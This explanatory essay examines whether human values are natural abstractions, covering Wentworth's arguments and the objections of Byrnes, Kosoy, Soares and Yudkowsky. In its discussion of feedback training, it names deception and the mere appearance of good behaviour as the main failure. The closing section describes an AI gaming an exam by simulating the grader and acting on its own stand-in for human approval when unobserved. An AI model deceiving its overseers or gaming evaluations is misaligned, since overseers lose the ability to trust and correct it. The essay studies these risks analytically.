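# Are human values natural abstractions? An objection to John Wentworth's route to aligned AI

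## What is a natural abstraction, and how could it help align AI?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the physical world favours certain high-level concepts, and that many kinds of minds, including AIs, will form roughly the same ones. For example, a person who looks at a wood sees trees rather than a cloud of molecules. If the hypothesis is right, many other kinds of minds would also form something like the concept of a tree. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people want), has developed the idea since about 2020, mostly in posts on the web forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

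If Wentworth is right, an AI system that learned about the world would arrive at concepts that people could recognise. He has suggested that human values might be among them, in which case people would have much less work to do in telling it what they want. The objection is that minds could agree about trees and water bottles but still differ over values.

Wentworth split the hypothesis into three parts in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a May 2022 episode of Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research. First, the physical world has a broad class of abstractions that many kinds of agents will converge on if they have been shaped by some selection pressure, such as evolution or neural network training. Second, these are mostly the abstractions that humans use. Third, they mostly come from information relevant at a distance.

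"For the most part" leaves room for exceptions. Wentworth acknowledged on the podcast that some human concepts may not match any natural abstraction. He said one sign of this is that people using the same word get confused whenever they talk to each other, because no two of them have quite the same concept. A concept can have fuzzy edges and still be natural. A whale is at the border of the fish cluster and also belongs with the mammals, and both clusters are real enough. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he had described the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim and proposed building an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would identify the abstractions in any environment so that people could check whether they recognised them.

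### Information at a distance

In his August 2020 essay *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth defined a natural abstraction roughly as a concept that summarises all the information about a thing that is relevant to anything far away, without depending much on what exactly counts as "far". For example, someone standing fifty metres from an oak can see its height and rough shape, but can't detect the exact position of one molecule in the trunk, because the random motion of the air in between obscures its effect. Other trees count as far away too, so the concept "tree" also includes whatever we can learn about other trees from one of them.

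An abstraction can describe an object with far fewer numbers than it would take to describe every particle. Wentworth's example on the podcast was the water bottle beside him, which has something like a mole of particles (about 6 × 10²³), but whose position and orientation take only six numbers to describe.

A year after the essay, he gave the intuition a mathematical form in *The Telephone Theorem*, named after the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. The air between a hot toaster and a distant thermometer is like such a line, with each layer of molecules passing on information about the toaster's temperature. According to the theorem, over a long enough chain, information is lost completely unless the links pass it on almost perfectly. The amount of information about the original message can never increase from one step to the next, and it cannot fall below zero, so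 it must level off. After that, each further step loses almost nothing, which means that whatever information remains is being passed on nearly intact.

Information can survive like this only if some quantity computed from one layer equals a quantity computed from the next. In a sealed box of gas, collisions soon scramble the molecules' positions and speeds, but the energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay constant. Physicists already describe a gas by those three quantities, or by the equivalent temperature, density and pressure.

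The equality may also hold only in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match a first, throws the first away, cuts two more to match each of those, and so on, with an independent error of standard deviation σ at every cut. No single string preserves the original length, but the average length of each generation does much better, because the new errors average out more as the number of strings grows. The variances they add to the average sum to σ²(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = σ², so after any number of generations the average is still at least as good as one direct measurement of the first string.

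The theorem doesn't prove that the surviving summary is small, since a line of players who copy every message perfectly also satisfies it. The claim that the world's summaries are compact is a separate, empirical one. A commenter on the post, in what they called an uncharitable summary, found the mathematics close to tautological and saw no general way to find the conserved quantities in a given system.

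### Natural latents

The current formal version is defined for two parts of a system instead of a long chain. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain its observations. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) call such a variable natural if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that the parts are statistically independent once the variable is known, so learning one gives no further information about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ), where X₁ and X₂ are the parts and Λ is the variable. The second, redundancy, is that each part alone is enough to work out the variable. Both conditions may hold only approximately, as they usually do in interesting cases.

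For example, suppose we toss a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and treat the first 500 tosses as one part and the last 500 as the other. While we don't know the bias, each half helps us predict the other, so 300 heads in the first half is a good reason to expect about 300 in the second. Once we learn that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the first half no longer helps us predict the second, which means the bias satisfies mediation. It also satisfies redundancy, because the share of heads in either half will usually fall within about four percentage points of 60%, and we can therefore estimate the bias to that precision from either half alone. The bias, suitably rounded, is thus an approximate natural latent. It would not be one with only two tosses, one in each part, because heads is the more likely result for both a 60% coin and a 90% coin, and a single head does little to tell us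 which we have.

Wentworth and Lorell quantify the approximation for a coarser variable, which side comes up more often in a batch of 1,000 tosses. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, seeing a second batch of 1,000 leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. For comparison, a fair toss has one bit of uncertainty. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from coins that are very close to fair.

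The two conditions matter because of a theorem about translation. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two parts, and each has a latent variable that fully explains the connection between those parts. Alice's variable is guaranteed to be computable from Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural. Intuitively, naturalness is sufficient because everything the two parts share must pass through Bob's variable, and they share Alice's variable, since it can be read from either part. Naturalness is necessary because Bob could use either part itself as his variable, so Alice's variable must be readable from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

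This is a real result, but it has limits that matter for values. It applies only where a natural latent exists, which is not everywhere, and to agents who agree on their predictions and on how to divide the system. It also guarantees only that translation is possible in principle. If Bob stores all 500 tosses, the coin's bias is in his head only in the sense that someone could estimate it by counting the heads. The theorem doesn't imply that he keeps it as a separate, easily found quantity. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that he might, because a mind with limited room to pass information around has reason to use the smallest variable that mediates between the parts, which is the natural latent.

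### Learning a word from a few examples

Wentworth's favourite everyday evidence for a restricted stock of concepts is how quickly children learn words. A baby who is shown an apple once or twice while someone says "apple" more or less learns the word, which seems astonishing given how many other things it could mean.

There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible pictures of 10 bits each. A classifier for "apple" assigns yes or no to every picture, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible classifiers, a number with 309 digits. Each labelled example settles the answer for one picture, which halves the number of possible classifiers. After five examples 2¹⁰¹⁹ remain, and for any picture not yet shown, half of them assign yes and half assign no. A learner with no prior preference among classifiers would therefore need all 1,024 labels. A learner that started with a list of 1,000 candidate concepts could need only ten,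 if each example ruled out half of the remaining candidates. For one-megabyte pictures, a learner without such a list would need 2 to the power of 8,000,000 labels.

So babies must start with a short list of things that a word might mean, or build one up by looking around. It is less clear where the list comes from, because babies share a type of brain as well as a world, and either could explain why their lists match. One commenter under *Alignment By Default* thought the learned patterns depend on both the world and the learner's built-in expectations, such as that patterns recur and that they stay together in space and time. The commenter's example of a concept nobody picks up unprompted was "head or thumb but not any other body part". On this account, minds converge to the extent that they share such expectations, and the commenter thought future learning algorithms probably would share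 them. Artificial networks are built differently from brains, so evidence from them supports the hypothesis more strongly than evidence from babies does.

### The argument of *Alignment By Default*

Natural abstractions are relevant to alignment because of what people care about. Wentworth said on AXRP that he cares about his pants, windows and trees, and not so much about quantum field fluctuations. Searching for a way to specify human values in terms of fundamental physics would be hopeless, and a list of natural abstractions would shorten the search immensely. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth goes further and says that ordinary machine learning, with no special alignment technique, might produce a system that pursues human values, though it probably won't.

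Wentworth starts with the obstacle that a model can predict people's behavior without showing where their values are represented in it. A simulation that tracked every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they do, including what they do because of their values, so in one sense it would contain those values. But nobody could use it to specify what a machine should aim for, because nothing in the simulation marks which pattern of molecules is the values. Wentworth calls the way a concept is represented inside a model its embedding, and pointing to values means specifying their embedding.

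The same obstacle ought to arise for trees, since a molecular simulation of a forest does not mark the trees either. Yet by 2020 researchers had found neural networks, trained only to predict, in which a single neuron, or one direction in the activity of a few neurons, responded to trees. Wentworth's explanation was that "tree" is a natural abstraction. Unlike a molecular simulation, a real network cannot pass all its information around, so it comes to rely on compact summaries. He does not think good performance requires this, and noted on the podcast that a system could scramble its input, unscramble it at the output, and perform just as well while its internal activity looked like noise. But he expects training to favour solutions that survive small changes to the data or to the network's parameters, and he expects those solutions to use natural abstractions.

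Wentworth thought that human values, like trees, were probably a natural abstraction. Many LessWrong readers would have disagreed, on the grounds that values are a heap of heuristics that happened to help human ancestors reproduce. He replied that a tree is an evolved mess too, yet "tree" is still a good abstraction. Since a tree is an object and values are a property of an object, he compared "human" to "tree", and human values, roughly, to a tree's branching pattern. The information summed up in "tree" divides approximately into components, one of which is the branching pattern, and he expected the information summed up in "human" to divide the same way, with values as one component. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values, though he later narrowed the scope of that estimate.

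The next stage is training on feedback about what people want. This feedback is always a proxy. If human raters approve of answers that merely sound right, a system that fits their ratings perfectly will learn to sound right. Wentworth's hope depends on the ratings being so noisy that they fit real human values about as well as they fit the raters' habits. A system that already contains a simple embedding of values can then score well by using that embedding "as a proxy for our proxy", as Wentworth puts it, and may never gain anything from modelling the raters instead.

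For this to work, the data must be good enough to favour values over unrelated goals, yet too poor to reveal how the ratings were produced. Wentworth conceded that there may be no such middle range, and that most training objectives in use would fall outside it. Developers might find it by trial and error, keeping the systems that seem to behave well. But this selects for the appearance of good behaviour, and he expected the plan to fail mainly through deception, intended or not. He gave this stage a 10–20% chance of success if the first succeeded.

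Multiplying the two estimates gives between 0.7 × 0.1 = 7% and 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%, which agrees with his overall short-term figure of about 10%. He was more pessimistic about the second stage; even if the first were certain, the total would be only 10–20%. He halved the figure for the long term, because people would then be trusting the system to design its successors without a sure way to tell whether it was aligned. He still thought the route worth attention, because a system that aimed at a basically correct model of human values would have no built-in error for its successors to magnify. Methods that fit a utility function to human behaviour would have such an error if human values are not a utility function.

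Wentworth also mentioned a more direct route, which is to open up a trained network, find the embedding of values and use it. But nobody knows what kind of mathematical object to look for, a problem related to the example of branching patterns. When Wentworth explained his 70%, he attributed the largest share of his doubt to the question of how to treat properties of natural abstractions. Two observers can trace the branches of the same oak and compare drawings, but they can only infer a person's values from what the person does and says, which also reflects beliefs, habits, mistakes and a wish to look good. A model might predict all of that behaviour from components that don't match what people mean by values. So it is unclear whether "what humans value" is one of the parts into which information about humans naturally divides, or a distinction that only someone with human concerns would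 draw.

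## Does Wentworth claim that human values themselves are natural abstractions?

Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who gave the "head or thumb" example, raised this doubt in a comment on *Alignment By Default* in the winter of 2021–22, during LessWrong's review of posts from 2020. He agreed with the essay that an AI might pick up a concept from a few examples, as people do. If a stranger who doesn't speak our language points at two power outlets in turn, we take them to mean power outlets, not "places to avoid touching with a screwdriver". But he thought "human values" could mean at least two things, and that neither would be a good target for an AI.

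"Human values" could mean what an ideal philosopher would conclude after a very long period of reflection. Byrnes said he wouldn't recognise that if he saw ten examples of it, so he doubted it was much of a natural abstraction. The phrase could also mean whatever people mean when they use it. An AI trained on human language would learn that concept whether or not the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, because people talk about human values. But Byrnes considered the everyday concept full of contradictions. He expected an AI that maximised "human values", as the average YouTube video uses the phrase, to put on many displays of virtue and do little to improve the world.

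Wentworth replied that he was fairly confident that the inputs to human values, the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He said he was much less sure that the values themselves are, for the reasons Byrnes had given.

Two neighbours may agree on what counts as an oak, a road and a child, and still disagree about whether to fell the oak to widen the road to the school. They share the inputs to their values but weigh the oak against the road differently, and an AI would have to get that weighing right to act on behalf of either.

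### How his position changed

Wentworth has since described the essay as if it had always been about inputs. In a comment that same winter on Callum McDougall's survey of the hypothesis, he said his 70% had been the probability that both the hypothesis is true and the inputs to human values are natural abstractions. By then he had raised it to at least 85%. He told Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on learning theory, that nearly everyone he had talked to about the essay had missed that his claim was about inputs.

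In 2020 Wentworth asked whether human values are a natural abstraction. He answered that they are probably one of the components into which information about humans divides, and put the probability of a simple embedding of human values at 70%. He didn't distinguish the values from their inputs. The rest of his argument also depends on the stronger claim that the values themselves are natural abstractions, because a system can use its model of human values "as a proxy for our proxy" only if it has such a model. A system that knows about trees, cars and people doesn't necessarily have one. So we can't replace the 70% with 85% and get a better overall chance of success, because he assumed that the system already had an embedding of values when he gave training on feedback a 10–20% chance, and the 85% is about something else.

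Wentworth doubts that values are natural mainly because they vary between cultures much more than the concept of a tree does. McDougall replied that people who disagree about, for example, why liberty matters or how much of it to trade for other things could hardly have the argument without some shared concept of liberty. He thought this might even count in favour of the hypothesis, but added that European imperialism has influenced every culture and that human minds are all very similar.

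His example also shows that the line between values and their inputs isn't always sharp. We can identify an oak without caring about it, but people who disagree about how much liberty matters often also disagree about what counts as liberty, such as whether a tax reduces it. The case that the inputs are natural abstractions is therefore stronger for oaks than for the moral and political concepts that people also care about.

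By October 2022 Wentworth called himself agnostic about whether human values are natural abstractions. A reader of Nate Soares's argument that niceness is unnatural had suggested that Wentworth no longer believed they were. Wentworth answered that he endorsed the claim about the inputs to values, that this claim implies nothing about values themselves, and that his 2020 essay had explained the distinction poorly. He guessed that niceness and cooperation were more likely than human values to be natural abstractions, but he wasn't very confident of that either. He considered it an empirical question which value-loaded concepts are natural, and in which environments, and he hoped people could answer it before anyone built a superhuman AI.

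Another commenter in that thread pointed out an ambiguity in the claim. Most alien civilisations would probably have the concept of a sphere, but few would think of the shape of a human body unless they had met us. Once they had, they would soon want a shorthand for it. The commenter thought human values were like the human shape. Wentworth's 2020 argument needs no more than this, since an AI trained on human data has, in effect, met humans. But this reading brings back Byrnes's problem, because there may be several valid ways to describe what one person values, and several more to combine the values of many people. The commenter hoped there would at least be only a few such ways.

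Wentworth's plans for alignment became less tied to values as well. In *The Plan* (2023), he proposed looking through an AI's internal concepts for "a good alignment target", which doesn't have to be human values. In November 2025, he wrote in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* that we don't really know what human values are, or even "whether they're A Thing at all".

He still offered a way to look for them. On his account, a person's values are roughly whatever gives them a feeling of yearning, or "yumminess", when they imagine it. His examples included a great night of dancing, watching the city alone from his balcony, and having a mathematical theory of the internal structure of minds. He contrasted values with Goodness, which is what people tell each other they ought to value, such as not stealing or respecting one's elders. Values and Goodness overlap, especially in love, but they can also conflict.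 For example, many societies have told gay men not to be attracted to men, which mostly made them ashamed without changing what they wanted.

Byrnes objected that Wentworth had left out norms that people internalize. For example, a 12-year-old girl may passionately want to wear a crop top with giant sweatpants because the teenagers she admires do, and she would be insulted to hear that she was only copying them. Wentworth accepted the point and said that a desire is part of someone's values once it triggers the feeling by itself, whatever its origin.

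Another commenter counted helping sick friends among their values, but found the thought of delivering a friend's groceries mostly annoying. This is a harder case for Wentworth, because his test would exclude something most people would readily call a value. The commenter also objected that values change, citing Communists who came to yearn for communism so much that they endured torture for it. Wentworth agreed that this happens and compared it to heroin, which can also overwrite what people want, and which they avoid because of their current values.

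If this account is right, values differ from person to person and can change within one life, which makes it less likely that an AI's model of the world contains a single thing called "human values". The comparison with branching patterns could still hold. Every oak has a branching pattern, but the positions of one oak's branches tell us little about the positions of another's. Similarly, an AI may naturally learn that humans have values but have to work out what those values are person by person.

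### The pointers problem

Even if Wentworth is right only about the inputs, that would help with the problem he considered the main conceptual barrier to alignment in November 2020. In *The Pointers Problem*, he asked what the things we value correspond to in the world, or in an AI's model of it.

He used a simplified person who has a model of the world and always picks the action a that maximises expected utility, E[u(X) | do(a)]. Here X is the variables in the person's model, u(X) is how good they consider a given state of those variables, and do(a) means taking the action. Most of the variables are latent, which means the person can't observe them directly. For example, they infer a tree or someone else's happiness from light and sound. Yet they care about the variables themselves and not about their own estimates, just as we want other people to be happy and not only to look happy to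 us.

However, the variables belong to the person's model and may match nothing outside it. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If ghosts don't exist, it is unclear what an AI should do for this person.

An AI that relied on people's estimates could do terrible things. Suppose it asks someone to rank possible worlds from pictures. In one world a genocide is taking place in a remote country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a similar one without the genocide. They give a low rank only to worlds where the pictures include news broadcasts showing mass graves. The AI may then conclude that people object to genocide only when it is on the news.

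Wentworth considered asking the person to rank the AI's possible actions instead. But nobody can foresee all of an action's consequences, and the person's model of the world may be wrong. They may even lack the concepts to understand the action, as a premodern thinker would if asked about genetic engineering. Watching what people do can't reveal all their values either, because someone can care about the happiness of strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect.

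If the AI uses the person's model of the world, it inherits the person's mistakes. If it uses its own model, that model may not include the things the person cares about. One review in *Reviews 2020*, a collection of forum users' retrospectives, describes the problem as translating a utility function from the person's model into the AI's better one.

Natural abstractions would make much of this translation possible. Wentworth argued that even an alien with a radically different model of the world could notice that trees are a repeating pattern, and that examining one tree gives information about others. If "tree" is natural, the person's model and the AI's will both have a variable for it, and the AI can treat what happens to trees as an input to the person's values. It would correctly find no such match for ghosts. The theorem about Alice and Bob is a later result of this kind, but it assumes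 that they make the same predictions, whereas we would want an AI's help most where it predicts better than we do.

The same idea came up on AXRP in May 2022, when Wentworth read a suggestion in Filan's notes that human values assign a number to each possible world. He called this sloppy because, even for an ideal utility maximiser, the inputs are variables in a person's model, not whole worlds. The world, he said, consisted of quantum fields long before any human model included them. An agent can maximise expected utility without its variables matching anything real, but the natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect that some of them do. The hypothesis also has another use, which is to narrow the search for human values to macroscopic things.

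In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth wrote that the conceptual difficulty lay in the pointers and not in the values. That seems too optimistic, because an AI with the right inputs would still have to find out how much people care about each of them.

### What the inputs leave open

Suppose the neighbours' dispute involves three yes-or-no features: whether the oak stays, whether the road gets wider, and whether the school remains open. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible outcomes. A person who is never indifferent between two outcomes could rank them in 8! = 40,320 ways. An AI that understood all three features perfectly would still have to find out which ranking the person held.

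The AI could ask the person to choose between two outcomes at a time. Even if every answer ruled out half of the remaining rankings, 15 answers could distinguish only 2¹⁵ = 32,768 rankings, so the AI might need 16 or more. With ten features there would be 1,024 outcomes, and the AI might need about 8,770 answers.

The strongest fallback for Wentworth's argument relies on human values having more structure than an arbitrary ranking, which they presumably do. In his exchange with Kosoy, he said it would be enough if human values, whatever they are, added little complexity to a system that had already learned many natural abstractions. This requires only that the values can be described briefly in terms of things like trees, cars and people, even if no other mind would form the concept of human values unprompted.

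Kosoy had already explained why that would help. An AI might observe the world constantly but only occasionally receive a label, such as "good" or "bad". If the rule behind the labels is complicated, the AI would normally need many labels to learn it. But if the same rule is simple when stated in terms of the processes that produce the observations, the AI can learn about those processes from its plentiful unlabelled data and needs labels only for what is left. This argument doesn't depend on the AI being a neural network, and Kosoy was confident that someone could make it rigorous.

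The neighbours' dispute shows how far the number of questions might fall. Suppose the AI knows that each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount of value, whatever happens with the other two. Each feature can count for or against an outcome, which gives 2³ = 8 possibilities. There are 3! = 6 orders of importance, and the most important feature either outweighs the other two together or doesn't. That leaves 8 × 6 × 2 = 96 rankings. Seven well-chosen questions with two possible answers each could in principle be enough to distinguish them, because they allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations of answers.

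The saving is large, but it depends on the assumption about structure. Someone might want the wider road if the school stays open and object to it if the school closes. Their ranking is not among the 96, so an AI that considered only those would never find it, however many questions it asked. Nobody knows what form real human values have, or how complicated they are once we can take natural abstractions for granted. Kosoy pointed out that this weakens Wentworth's criticism of methods that fit a utility function to human behaviour. If human values aren't a utility function, Wentworth's own approach also requires someone to work out what they are.

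She also warned that natural abstractions can reduce the data an AI needs to learn human values but can't eliminate the need for it. The AI also needs some model of how the data relate to values, and that model can be wrong. The AI might even settle on a different natural abstraction. Kosoy's example was the "values" that emerge from competition within a society, which can differ from what any of its members want.

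Wentworth has little faith in what people say they want. On AXRP he said he is extremely sceptical when people tell him their favourite food is "kale salad", because the answer sounds meant to impress others rather than based on enjoying the food. People also leave out most of what they want. Someone who asks an AI how to make an exotic material probably won't think to add that it shouldn't turn the whole Earth into solar panels to get the energy. Collecting more answers helps with random mistakes, because they tend to cancel out. But if most people misstate their preferences in the same way, an AI that learns from a million of them will still get those preferences wrong.

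## Why might minds agree about trees but not about values?

A reader argued in a 2021 comment on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that an AI can recover a human concept by studying the world only if the concept depends mostly on the thing it describes, and not on the evolution, culture or biology of the people who use it. The reader thought "tree" was more likely than "justice" to meet this condition.

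### Justice and evolutionary history

Part of what people mean by justice may come from the logic of cooperation. Any group that shares food has to deal with members who take and never give, so very different social species might all have a concept of cheating. But the commenter expected the human concept of justice to depend on our social instincts as well. Those instincts are detailed, and evolution could easily have produced different ones, because its course depends so much on accidents. If the commenter is right, human justice isn't one of a few natural options that an AI could find by thinking about cooperation.

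Suppose two people go fishing, and one catches 80 fish and the other 20. They could take 50 each, or each keep their own catch. Both rules are simple enough that many kinds of minds might think of them. But a society whose instincts gave the two rules equal weight would give the better fisher 65 fish, and one that put 60% of the weight on equality would give them 62. Every other weighting gives another possible sense of fairness, and nothing about fishing favours one weighting over the rest.

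Another commenter reached a similar view from neuroscience. As they understood Byrnes's posts, the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, learns about the world with one fairly uniform algorithm, which could explain why people's concepts of the world are so alike. Other parts of the brain have many specialised structures that evolution shaped in detail, and our values may depend on those. If so, research on natural abstractions would do more to improve AI's models of the world than to explain human values.

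Replying to the comment about justice, Wentworth said that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, which means that no other natural abstraction is only slightly different from "tree". Minds don't all have to use the same ones. Prehistoric people on an island near the equator would probably have no concept of snow, and an alien who observed the Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would probably have no concept of trees. So what a mind cares about affects which abstractions it uses, but not which ones are available. If two people both have an intuitive concept of snow, it is the same concept, even if they define it differently.

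One reader disagreed, expecting concepts to shift gradually with small changes in a mind's values, senses or training. Wentworth answered with a plot of points that fall into six clumps. Different clustering algorithms will disagree slightly about the edges of each clump. Some may find two or three groups instead of six, and a bad one may find only one, but they won't produce a smooth range of answers between six groups and one.

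This is a good answer for snow, but for justice it assumes what the commenter doubted. Wentworth said we could define human concepts precisely without a detailed model of human values if the set of natural abstractions is discrete and doesn't depend on values, and if human concepts come from that set. The commenter questioned whether justice does. In the fishing example, equal shares and keeping one's own catch might be two of the clumps, but a sense of fairness that awards 62 fish is in neither. Wentworth could treat the difference between 62 and 65 as a slight disagreement about the edges of one concept. People can usually ignore a disagreement about whether a tall shrub is a tree, but the two fishers would be arguing about those three fish.

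The commenter also pointed out that a summary that keeps everything relevant can be the same for everyone, but one that has to leave things out depends on what its user wants to keep. Human minds are small, so many of our concepts may be summaries that leave things out. Wentworth replied that we can refer to a summary without having it in our heads. For example, trees share a lot of DNA, and we can talk about that shared sequence without being able to recite it. When people discovered that wood is made of cells, they didn't conclude that they had been wrong to call the things trees. People could also mean something definite by "justice" without being able to define it, but only if the word has something definite to refer to.

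The law of property is a useful test, because ownership lies somewhere between trees and justice. American law traditionally held that a landowner also owned the air above the land, to an indefinite height. Once aeroplanes were invented, this would have let landowners forbid flights, so the law changed. A commenter saw this as people reshaping a concept to serve something else they valued, fast travel. Wentworth thought the concept had stayed the same and people had merely defined it badly. His reading requires the older concept to have already excluded flight paths before anyone needed them. More likely, the concept didn't settle the matter, and people decided by weighing travellers' interests against landowners'.

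Wentworth's discussion of whales on AXRP suggests another way to test "justice". Filan had mentioned that some biblical texts seem to count whales as fish. Wentworth said that biologists now have good reason to class whales with mammals, because they mostly study genomes and metabolism, but that "fish" is still the more useful category for thinking about the shape of a whale's body. He treats constant confusion among the people who use a word as a sign of a bad concept, and people who use "fish" don't show that confusion.

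By that standard, "justice" does surprisingly well. Almost everyone would call it unjust to jail a person known to be innocent. A supporter and an opponent of inheritance tax can often predict each other's verdict on a new case, so each must have some idea what the other means by the word. But they may still accuse each other of misusing it. Wentworth said in the same interview that some words are under social pressure to be bad abstractions, and "justice" is a plausible example, since people want their own policies to count as just. The disagreement is also harder to resolve than the one about whales, because a country has to settle on one inheritance tax, while a biologist can use one category for genomes and the other for body shape.

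### Senses and needs

Alfred Harwood (2024) argued in *Abstractions are not Natural* that when minds share concepts, this is almost entirely because the minds are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue, however long it studies the same scene as a system with a colour camera. Mice presumably have a concept of the vibrations of a cat approaching from behind, and people don't, because we don't need it.

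Harwood's clearest example is a game on a board of 6 × 6 pixels, each black or white. System A gets a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. System B gets a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the 4 × 4 square in the middle. Both must keep their programs short, so they can't store a separate rule for each pixel. Harwood expected A to form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B to form "rim" and "middle", even though they have the same board and the same senses.

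Wentworth replied that he expects convergence only among systems with fairly general abilities. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but they formed concepts of both as their abilities grew. A narrow system may need only a few of the natural abstractions in its environment, whereas a very capable one will need nearly all of them, whatever its goals. The capable system could instead simulate the world particle by particle, but that would take vastly more computation. He accepted that the hypothesis would be in doubt if capable, general systems with different goals failed to converge.

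This seems right for trees, because an agent with almost any large project on Earth will have to deal with them. It is less clear why such an agent would need a concept of human fairness, unless it also has to deal with humans. As a comment on Harwood's post explains, if both systems play on the same board, A has to predict what B will do, so it has a reason to learn "rim" and "middle" too.

However, learning B's concepts wouldn't give A a reason to want what B wants. Both systems want the 8 pixels in the upper half of the middle square to be black and the 10 on the lower part of the rim to be white. They want opposite colours for the other 18 of the 36 pixels. If A understood B perfectly, it could use that knowledge to get the colour it wants in more of those 18.

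### Niceness among other minds

*Niceness is unnatural* (2022) argues against the hope that training an AI among people, or among other AIs, could lead it to care about them. The reasoning behind the hope is that being nice is often useful, and people are good at spotting those who only pretend to care. The paper is by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He attributed the hopeful view partly to Wentworth, as far as he understood him.

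Soares's first reason is that niceness is only one way to get its benefits. It presumably helped our ancestors have more children by making it easier to form alliances. They could also have gained allies through a long record of honesty, or by having minds that others could inspect. An AI might be able to let others inspect its mind much more easily than a person can.

His second reason is that niceness has many details. A mind that adopts some of its allies' goals still has to settle how many to adopt, how long to stay patient, how to guard against exploitation, which kinds of cheating to watch for, and where tolerance ends and friendship begins. If each of these five questions had ten possible answers, there would be 100,000 combinations. Soares expected a very different mind to arrive at something people wouldn't recognise as nice. But that doesn't follow from the number of combinations,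 because people might find most of them nice enough. One commenter on *Niceness is unnatural* said the argument depends on how sensitive the outcome is to such details, and asked Soares to address that directly.

The third reason is that an AI might not empathize as people do. People probably understand others using much of the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves, which would explain why imagining someone else's pain can hurt. An AI might have nothing that corresponds to pain, or might model people separately from how it models itself. Training that would make a child kind could therefore leave the AI indifferent.

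Soares thought that even if an AI became somewhat nice, it might stop being nice once it began to examine its own goals. Suppose it noticed that it was nice only when a smiling person was in front of its camera. It could resolve the inconsistency by being nice to people far away too, or by no longer being nice to anyone. A commenter replied that an AI that already valued altruism, and approved of valuing it, would try to avoid changes that would remove that value. This is plausible, but it applies only once the AI has the value and approves of it, and the commenter agreed that getting an AI to that point is probably not easy.

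Some replies accepted much of this argument but drew a different conclusion. One reader thought "Niceness is contingent" would be a better title, because niceness occurs often and reliably in nature. Another pointed out that evolution's accidents affect our niceness only through the design of human minds, so anyone who understood that design could try to build something similar without repeating our evolution. Engineers might be able to make a nice AI this way, but this doesn't suggest that AIs will become nice by themselves.

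Wentworth also agreed in part. He thought that even if human niceness is a natural abstraction, it may be one only in an environment made up mainly of human minds. The commenter who compared human values to the human shape, rather than to a sphere, said this is bad news for plans that rely on training an AI to develop its own altruism, because the AI's preferences wouldn't easily come to match ours. But the commenter added that developers could still look for the concept of human values inside an AI that deals with humans, and direct the AI's planning towards it.

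Soares's argument is mainly about what an AI would want, so it counts against the first kind of plan much more than the second. A con artist can understand kindness very well without being kind. The second kind of plan requires only that the AI understand human values and that there be some way to make it act on that understanding.

### Concepts that depend on the mind that uses them

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, has a reason to doubt that an AI would even understand human values. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guessed that most of their disagreement about AI came from Yudkowsky's rejection of the natural abstraction hypothesis. He quoted Yudkowsky's earlier claim that an AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth gave about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky was basically right about this, and said a 99% chance of doom would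 be reasonable in that case.

Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate than the quotation. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because electrons are part of the natural world that it has to predict. He expected less agreement on concepts about actions, and least on reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example was "easy to understand", which depends on who is trying to understand. An AI may have nothing like our sense of effort, and might instead sort problems by which of seven methods works on them. He considered human values heavily reflective too.

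It isn't obvious which concepts are reflective. A participant in the discussion listed "appealing" as reflective and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not. Someone disagreed about "marriage", because after a legal divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest might say the couple had never been married, while others would say they had. Another participant said values seem reflective because many of the things people want are states of their own minds, such as being happy or free from pain, and because people want some control over their own futures. By contrast, if a robot's only goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the universe, that goal hardly refers to the robot.

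A good reply to Yudkowsky is that human minds are also part of the world that an AI has to predict. Human values depend on what goes on inside people, but so does human behaviour, and treating people as if they pursue goals is an efficient way to predict them. The commenter who made this argument thought that an AI might even represent what people would come to value after more thought. When they watched a young cousin grow up, for instance, it helped to have some idea of what the cousin would care about later. Similarly, knowing the right answers to a mathematics exam helps someone predict students' mistakes.

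This reply shows that a concept can depend on human minds and still be one an AI has reason to learn. For example, we could study an alien species and work out what its members find easy to understand, even if we found different things easy. But the AI might need several such concepts, because what people say they value differs from what they pursue. Another commenter doubted that either of these would give clear answers in circumstances very unlike any that people have lived in. The first commenter also saw little reason to expect an AI's own goals to resemble its model of human goals.

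Wentworth, arguing against his own view, described how an AI could predict well without any human concepts. If it modelled everything as quantum fields, it could pass an exam by simulating the grader and choosing the answers that earned marks. A commenter asked why this would matter, since the same AI could predict whether a person would accept a plan. Another replied that the AI would eventually act where nobody was present to accept or reject its plans. It would then have to rely on its own stand-in for human approval, which might have matched people's judgments only while they were there to be predicted.

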